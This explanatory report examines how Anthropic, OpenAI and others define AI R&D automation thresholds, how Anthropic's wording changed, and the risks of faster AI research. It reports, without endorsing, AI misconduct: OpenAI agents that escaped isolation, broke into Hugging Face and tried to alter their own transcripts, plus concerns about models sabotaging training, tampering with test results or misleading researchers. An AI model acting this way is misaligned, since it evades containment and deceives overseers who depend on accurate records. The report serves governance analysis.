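# Thresholds for automated AI research in developers' risk frameworks, and the human researcher as the point of comparison

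## What AI research consists of, and why its automation is treated as a danger

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies that build highly capable AI systems publish policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Much of each policy concerns misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The policies also cover the ability to do AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable, although this ability harms nobody directly. Each of the three named companies has set a threshold at which AI would do enough of this work, or speed it up enough, to call for stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. They usually define this threshold by comparison with human researchers. Anthropic stated on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, based on models it expected to have in the future.

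### The work of building a model

Suppose a team at such a company suspects that a different mix of training data would make its next model better at mathematics. Someone first has to decide whether the idea deserves time ahead of a dozen others. The team then designs an experiment, usually on a small model because a large one costs too much. It writes the code, assembles the data, spreads the job over many machines and watches for faults. The results may be ambiguous or caused by a bug. If the idea still looks good, someone has to decide whether to use it in the main training run, where a mistake is expensive.

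Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks this cycle into more than sixty tasks, some as specific as detecting a fault during a training run and recovering the run. The tasks fall into six groups: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same groups to sort the work of OpenAI's staff.

The parts of AI research take very different amounts of time. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight researchers, whose accounts suggested that forming hypotheses and planning took relatively little time, while coding and debugging took a great deal. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single model component. The interviews predate current coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), which have since taken over much of the coding and debugging.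 OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work more coarsely, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). The job titles "research engineer" and "research scientist" roughly match this division, but the two kinds of work overlap in practice. All eight of Owen's interviewees did engineering as a core part of the job, even as they became more senior. In its usage figures, OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who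 build infrastructure or manage projects. A claim that AI can replace "researchers" therefore means little unless it specifies which researchers.

Labour is also only one input. Experiments and the AI agents that help with research both need compute, the processing power of large clusters of specialised chips. Training needs data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, though in mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts. These other inputs make productivity figures hard to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the agents alone do not explain the increase.

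### Risk frameworks and the if-then rule

A risk framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original principle as a conditional commitment to introduce stricter safeguards, for example against misuse or theft of the model, if a model exceeds a certain level of capability (the threshold).

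The "then" half can apply at different stages. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for systems at its High level, and during development as well for systems at its Critical level. For most dangers, waiting until deployment is tolerable, since a model that could help a terrorist does little harm while it stays inside the company. Waiting is harder to justify for a model that does AI research, because it would be most useful in the company's own laboratory.

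Thresholds for AI R&D come in two broad kinds. A substitution test is met when AI could do the work of specified human researchers. An acceleration test is met when AI progress is running faster than a specified baseline and AI is a plausible cause. Either kind can be hard to apply. Anthropic found its pre-set levels in general "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models clearly approached a threshold, but the available tests could not show whether they had passed it. Partly for that reason, the third version of its policy, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry.

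Two kinds of document report how a company has applied its framework. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and assess the risk from its models together. These reports cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significant extra risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

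Publishing a framework is becoming a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both laws count a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The European Union's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, also calls for a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public response to both California and the EU.

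These rules are poorly suited to automated research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that requirements tied to public release do not apply while a laboratory is using a model internally before releasing it. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify what companies should measure.

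### Testing models against people

Most of the evidence about thresholds starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and the model completes the task if its fix passes the project's own tests. Within two years, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to saturation, where they are too high to distinguish between strong models.

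Comparing a model with a researcher requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task, under stated time, tools and pay. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speedup, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with a person on the same task is more informative.

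METR, an independent evaluation group, built a more systematic baseline into RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks. In total, 61 experts made 71 attempts at the tasks under conditions equivalent to the AI agents'. METR's reasoning is that if agents do significantly worse than experts given the same resources, they probably cannot automate those experts' work. This does not imply that agents that match the experts can automate it.

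That inference holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a programming problem when it gets one attempt and cannot run its code, but solve it when it can run the code, read the error and try again. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which is the more serious error when a test is supposed to rule out a danger.

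### From faster research to greater danger

The extreme case of automated research is recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which in turn creates an even better one, and so on. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes a setup by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process. This is automated AI research, and it would become recursive if the resulting model replaced the agent and did the job better. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, with a system autonomously designing its own successor, had not arrived and was not inevitable.

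The first reason to treat automated AI research as a danger is that it could speed up AI development. As AI systems take on more research tasks, they add to the effective workforce, which then produces better systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Their central concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which years of advances take months or less.

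The speed of AI progress matters because finding and fixing a danger takes time, and much of that time does not shrink when models improve. Anthropic, for example, supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If progress sped up, the results would be even further out of date.

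Automated AI research would also bring other dangerous capabilities forward, and defences might not advance as quickly. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital and could speed up together. In biology, AI might accelerate the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may similarly lag behind capabilities research, because its progress is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate. Of the 25 AI researchers Field interviewed, 18 described automated research mainly as something that amplifies other risks.

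Loss of understanding is a separate problem that can arise even if research does not speed up. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and human review of that code has become a bottleneck. Researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour diverge from what their developers intended, they could corrupt the training of their successors without anyone being able to tell.

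In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity tests, each meant to be isolated from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape containment, but the idea that they would sabotage a successor remains conjecture. Automation could also help oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, and that a company can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, though it is unclear whether companies will spend the time and money to read the logs.

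Automating research also makes the theft of a model's weights more serious. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would give the thief the equivalent of a research staff, provided the thief had enough chips to run it, as a government or large company most likely would. According to a RAND report cited by Anthropic, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on networks cut off from the outside, to stop weights leaving and to contain the systems themselves.

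The last part of the argument is that automating research could concentrate power. A company that needs thousands of researchers also needs their consent, and any of them can object, resign or talk to the press. If it needed far fewer, a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous systems. Outsiders might also know less, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner as a secret tool than as a product. Of the 20 Field interviewees who clearly addressed this point, only four expected companies to release such models publicly. Six of all 25 interviewees expected a winner-take-all outcome. Chan, Winter and colleagues extend the reasoning to states. They argue that a modest lead in military research could become decisive, and that rivals who foresee this might act first. All of these risks would be smaller if the technology spread to competitors quickly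 enough.

### The case for mild acceleration

Sceptics mostly accept that AI helps with AI research but doubt that the help compounds. Sixteen of Field's 25 interviewees expressed this doubt at some point. The most common reason was that gradual improvement may not lead to general intelligence without a breakthrough in memory, creativity or the "taste" to tell a promising idea from a dull one.

Other doubts concern bottlenecks. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Experiments need compute, and adding researchers does not create more of it. Some processes take time, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more. The tasks AI does badly will come to take up most of the human effort and limit the pace of everything else. Anthropic's trouble with code review is an early example. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its figures for code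 and experiments.

Some critics also question the companies' motive for issuing warnings. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) noted that Anthropic's warning in June came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl on the companies' "hype train". A commercial interest is a fair reason to discount what a company announces about itself, but it isn't evidence about whether the bottlenecks hold. Individual employees have also raised concerns. Field counts 1,224 at frontier companies who signed a statement warning that their employers could be close to automating AI research.

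Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) cites interview-based research that puts it between a factor of two and twenty. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, concede that the evidence on compute is mixed and that productivity gains are not yet large enough for one, though they think newer systems are getting close. Much of the disagreement is about how much faster progress goes when research labour multiplies but the supply of chips does not.

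## Anthropic's threshold and how its wording changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of them introduced or reworded an AI R&D threshold. The human point of comparison changed from one junior researcher to the company's entire research staff. Anthropic used to promise particular safeguards at the threshold, and now recommends the most demanding ones to the whole industry.

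### From stolen weights to a thousandfold scale-up

The first version of Anthropic's framework had no AI R&D threshold in force. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, with stricter security and deployment rules at each level. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. Autonomous AI research appeared only among some early guesses about ASL-4, where a model would qualify if its weights, once stolen, would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". This description did not cover the speed of research inside Anthropic.

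Two other parts of the 2023 text became important later. Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the first proper threshold. A model would reach it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as judged by its performance on representative tasks, or if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic worried that faster development might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and thought that automated AI research might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

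Anthropic quantified "dramatic acceleration". It estimated that the effective training compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The threshold required two years of growth at that rate to happen in one year. Squaring 35 gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the factor were 2, the required growth would be only about 550-fold. The calculation referred to the world's most capable model, whoever built it.

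Version 2.0 also had a lower checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do by itself a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would treat the AI R&D threshold as ruled out for models below this checkpoint and would test the others for the threshold itself.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the full automation of the entry-level researcher's work, now without the phrase about representative tasks. AI R&D-5 was the dramatic acceleration, with the thousandfold figure unchanged. The split let Anthropic attach different safeguards to each:

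| | AI R&D-4 | AI R&D-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | ASL-3, against thieves without a state's resources | At least ASL-4, against states |
| Argument about misaligned goals | Required: name the main risks and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels | Expected |

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed that threshold. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train any equally or more capable model until that security was in place.

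As an exception, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI traces this clause to the first policy, which allowed such loosening only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 broadened the clause. So Anthropic had begun to make its promises depend on its competitors well before the 2026 rewrite.

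By May 2025, the threat Anthropic was concerned about had also changed. According to the version 2.2 entry in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the scenarios behind AI R&D-4 generally involve AI systems sabotaging the company from within. They generally do not involve theft of the model weights, which was the whole concern in 2023.

### One test in February 2026, two by April

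On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped AI R&D-4 and set a single threshold, which a model would reach if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was the idea behind AI R&D-5, without the thousandfold figure.

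The new wording was ambiguous because a model might "compress" two years of progress by doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or by doubling what each researcher gets done, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic said that readers had pointed this out and that it had always meant the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, states this in a footnote and adds that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In its example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold effective scale-up would have to bring an 81-fold one.

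Anthropic described the April changes as minor on its website, but in the policy's change log it referred to "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The substitution test was new, since version 3.0 had no test based on replacing staff. The acceleration test's baseline changed from the 2018–2024 average to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".

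Within three months, Anthropic found a problem with this new baseline. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that progress would slow by half without AI tools, but the tools exactly make up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not meet the threshold, because the same balance might hold indefinitely. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, therefore added a second baseline taken from past progress. It also changed the final condition to require that continuing the trend be "likely" to bring greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic wrote that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and that this had proven difficult to put into practice.

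The July text appears to be the latest version. Cotra (2026) still treated it as such on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. On 5 November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy but did not mention a new threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

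### The substitution test

Version 3.4 describes the threshold broadly, as AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. But for now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D. It considers this field easier to assess and better suited to AI's current strengths, and faster AI progress could lead to the other dangers anyway. A model that transformed weapons research but was mediocre at AI research would fit the description but meet neither of the two tests.

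Anthropic meets the substitution test if it determines that its models "would be able to fully substitute" for its "entire set" of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It defines competitive cost as within a factor of five.

The phrase "our models" is plural, so several systems can do the work together, and no single model has to be good at everything. Other companies' models do not count.

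The phrase "would be able to" makes the threshold a test of ability, so Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone. Dismissing people whose work its models could not do would not meet it.

"Fully substitute" is the most restrictive phrase. Models that did 95% of the work but still needed a few people to choose the research direction would not meet the threshold, however much faster they did that 95%. The policy does not specify whether the models must match the staff's speed, quality of work or collective rate of progress. It also does not specify whether human managers could still set goals and review results.

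The words "entire set" make the substitution test broader than AI R&D-4, which was about one junior employee, because the test includes the best people in the company and whatever they achieve as a group. The two job titles leave out other staff, such as executives and security teams. Defining the test by job title also means that the work the models must take over may get harder as the models improve, since researchers who hand their routine work to AI spend more of their time on what it does badly.

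The phrase "within a factor of 5" excludes a system that could replace the research staff only at far greater cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would qualify, and models that did it for $20 billion would not. Anthropic does not define which costs it compares. Pay is the obvious human cost, but researchers also use a great deal of compute for experiments, and counting that compute on both sides would make the models look relatively cheaper. A fall in the price of running models could also bring them within the factor of 5 without any gain in ability.

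### The acceleration test

A company could pass the acceleration test while still depending on its researchers. Part (a) of the test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both baselines. Part (b) requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

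"Expect" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met based on a forecast, as it did in November. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also allowed this, with the words "observed or projected". Allowing forecasts makes sense because safeguards that arrive after the acceleration may be too late. But Anthropic sets no time limit or minimum probability, so "expect" could cover both a 60% chance of doubled progress in two years and near-certainty of it next month.

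"Aggregate capabilities" excludes a jump in only one skill, such as coding. The policy names no index for measuring the aggregate. It also no longer specifies whose progress counts. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 referred to the world's most capable model, while version 3.4 refers only to AI, so Anthropic could measure its own models or the whole field. The two measurements could differ if one company pulled ahead of the rest.

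The baselines are easiest to follow with invented numbers. Let 1.0 be the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to research. Part (a) then works out as follows:

| Situation | Rate expected without AI's help | Actual rate | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown from other causes | 0.5 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| New chips supply most of the gain | 1.8 | 2.2 | No | No |
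| AI adds to a steady trend | 1.0 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |

Actual progress has to be at least twice the historical rate or the rate expected without AI, whichever is higher. The historical rate rules out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. The rate expected without AI rules out cases where progress doubles because of a chip boom, since more chips would have sped up progress anyway. Only the historical rate can be measured directly, and the other has to be estimated.

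Past progress counts as "extended" only if it lasted for at least three model generations, so one unusually good release cannot raise the baseline. The doubling itself has no minimum duration, and the policy does not define a generation. The policy also leaves open when AI help became "significant", and researchers were already using AI to write code by 2024. Choosing a late date would include some AI-assisted progress in the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 avoided this problem by using a fixed period.

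Part (b) requires Anthropic to establish only that automation plausibly produced the doubling. A stricter standard might never be met, because the causes are so hard to separate. The automation can cover research, engineering or both, so a laboratory where AI wrote all the code and people had all the ideas could still qualify. Extra staff, extra compute and "general productivity" do not count as automation. It is unclear what counts as general productivity, because an AI assistant that saves researchers time on email makes them more productive without automating research. The threshold also gives no figure for "substantially".

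The closing condition, that the trend "seems likely" to produce even greater acceleration, is stricter. It excludes a one-time gain, for instance if AI doubled the pace of progress and then hit a limit on experiments. The threshold can therefore be met with weak evidence of past acceleration, but only if there is stronger evidence that progress will accelerate further. When Anthropic relies on an expected doubling, it also has to predict what will follow that doubling.

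Cotra, who works at METR, condensed this to two conditions. Progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Days before the company's own announcement, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The same wording can evidently support different conclusions about when the threshold is crossed.

### Arguments in place of fixed levels

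Until version 3.0, passing a threshold was supposed to trigger a list of controls, with a separate list for each safety level. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail, put it into effect in May 2025 and found it workable. It never fully defined ASL-4. In version 3.4, Anthropic keeps the levels as labels for protections it already has. For future models it asks for "a strong argument" that the danger is contained, because it has found lists written in advance "overly rigid". It says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will then be enough.

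This partly continued an earlier change. Version 2.0 had replaced predefined tests with a reasoned argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but no third party has that authority over all the leading companies.

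Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 also included an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. According to GovAI, the old system also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had passed a higher threshold, because passing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

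Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has also included a remark that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. One strong reason to add them is that the present threshold is difficult to apply. Another is the large gap below it, where a model could do most of a laboratory's research without triggering any threshold. AI R&D-4 and the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks used to fill part of that gap, and Anthropic has not replaced either of them.

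### What meeting the threshold brings

Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's own plans for this threshold in one column of a table and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The company's plans are:

- ambitious research projects on security, aimed at unprecedented protection against the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution;
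- systematic alignment assessments, which study the model's behaviour and internal workings and include deliberate attempts to fool the auditing methods;
- internal red-teaming (attacks on the company's own safeguards) that finds more weaknesses than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together;
- Risk Reports on the state of this work, with outside review.

Most of these do not depend on reaching the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. They come largely from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. None of them requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model.

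The outside review depends more directly on the threshold. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI R&D threshold. At least one external reviewer must examine a Risk Report that covers such a model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance) can each determine that a report is significantly redacted. If none of them does, employees could object, since at least 200 of them see the full text.

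Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims or its redactions. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewer. However, Anthropic does not have to send a report with few redactions to a reviewer, although in the table of plans it promises external review without that exception.

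The definition of "highly capable" is also hard to apply with the acceleration test. In version 3.0 the threshold described what a particular model could do, whereas the acceleration test describes the pace of a whole field, possibly in the future. If Anthropic meets the test because of models it expects to build, it is unclear which existing model, if any, has "crossed" the threshold and so requires the review.

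Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the promises do not cover.

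### What Anthropic recommends but does not promise

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At the AI R&D threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would require roughly level 4 security on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers.

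The developer should make the same case about its own employees, including the chief executive, who may have access to internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety case, so the people judging it must consider whether the systems manipulated the evidence.

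Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to meeting the standard it recommends. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Each Risk Report must still discuss whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

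### Did version 3 weaken the policy?

GovAI identifies two losses for AI R&D. Anthropic no longer has a threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, and it no longer commits to the case about misaligned goals that came with it. These losses may matter less in practice than they seem to, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models. The loss at the upper threshold is larger, because protection against theft by states, which version 2.1 required for AI R&D-5, is only a recommendation in version 3.

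GovAI's wider complaint is that version 3.0 removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI thinks this makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that a candid Risk Report will not. It also fears that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. Its view still improved on closer reading, because it had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, the exception for competitors had made every promise conditional, and no existing protection got weaker. It still objects that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

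Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credited Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, and so made later agreements between laboratories and governments harder to trust. In a second post, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations while it leads the field, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

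Anthropic's main reply is the argument about competitors, along with its claim that realistic commitments are better than ones it could meet only by defining them loosely. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The dispute resurfaced in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments to slow or stop among several criticisms of the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filtering of biological content and the delayed release of Claude Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices, but they don't restore an obligation to do so. At the AI R&D threshold, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to continue, unless the case for continuing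 depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

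## The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI's framework says to halt development of a model that reaches its upper threshold for AI R&D until OpenAI has specified the safeguards such a model would need. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind attaches an instruction to halt to its own thresholds. Google DeepMind asks for tighter security and a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Several other large developers had no threshold for AI R&D in the frameworks they published in 2025.

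### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-improvement". OpenAI defines the last as an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has two levels, High and Critical.

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. This measures uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. The model acts as an assistant to researchers who still choose the problems, so it could reach High without being able to run a research project by itself.

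Fixing the baseline in 2024 stops the threshold from rising as staff get used to better tools. Comparing the model's help with that of human assistants also spares OpenAI from working out how much faster research would go overall, which is hard because it depends partly on compute. If every researcher could prepare twice as many experiments but the company had no spare chips to run them on, human assistants would have faced the same shortage. OpenAI still has to judge how much a good engineer would add, and it gives no figure for that.

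At the High level for automated AI research, OpenAI requires stronger security controls, mainly to protect the model's weights. At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A separate provision partly makes up for this difference by requiring OpenAI to report on its safeguards against a misaligned model whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any category.

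OpenAI treats High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require, since these take a long time to build. It released its first High model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026.

### OpenAI's Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". One of two sufficient signs is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it could appear before faster progress shows in finished models.

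The other sign is a lagging indicator, visible only once progress has sped up. The model must cause a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace must last for "several months". OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about twenty weeks.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has set a standard for the safeguards and security such a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out that standard. OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and putting the safeguards in place, and it needs no outside approval for either step.

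OpenAI has already gone through this process in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, was another reason for these measures.

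OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. On 1 September it formally rated Astra as Critical, in *Path to Astra*. So OpenAI acted before it was certain, and it made real sacrifices. Monitoring alone took roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covered. But some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI itself decided when the rest could resume. In practice, "halt further development" meant stopping the work that did not yet meet the new rules.

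A halt over self-improvement would be harder to end safely than one over cyberattacks, because isolating a model from the internet does a lot to prevent cyberattacks, but a model that does research has to be able to change code, data and experiments. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work".

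### The 2023 beta and the unfinished rewrite

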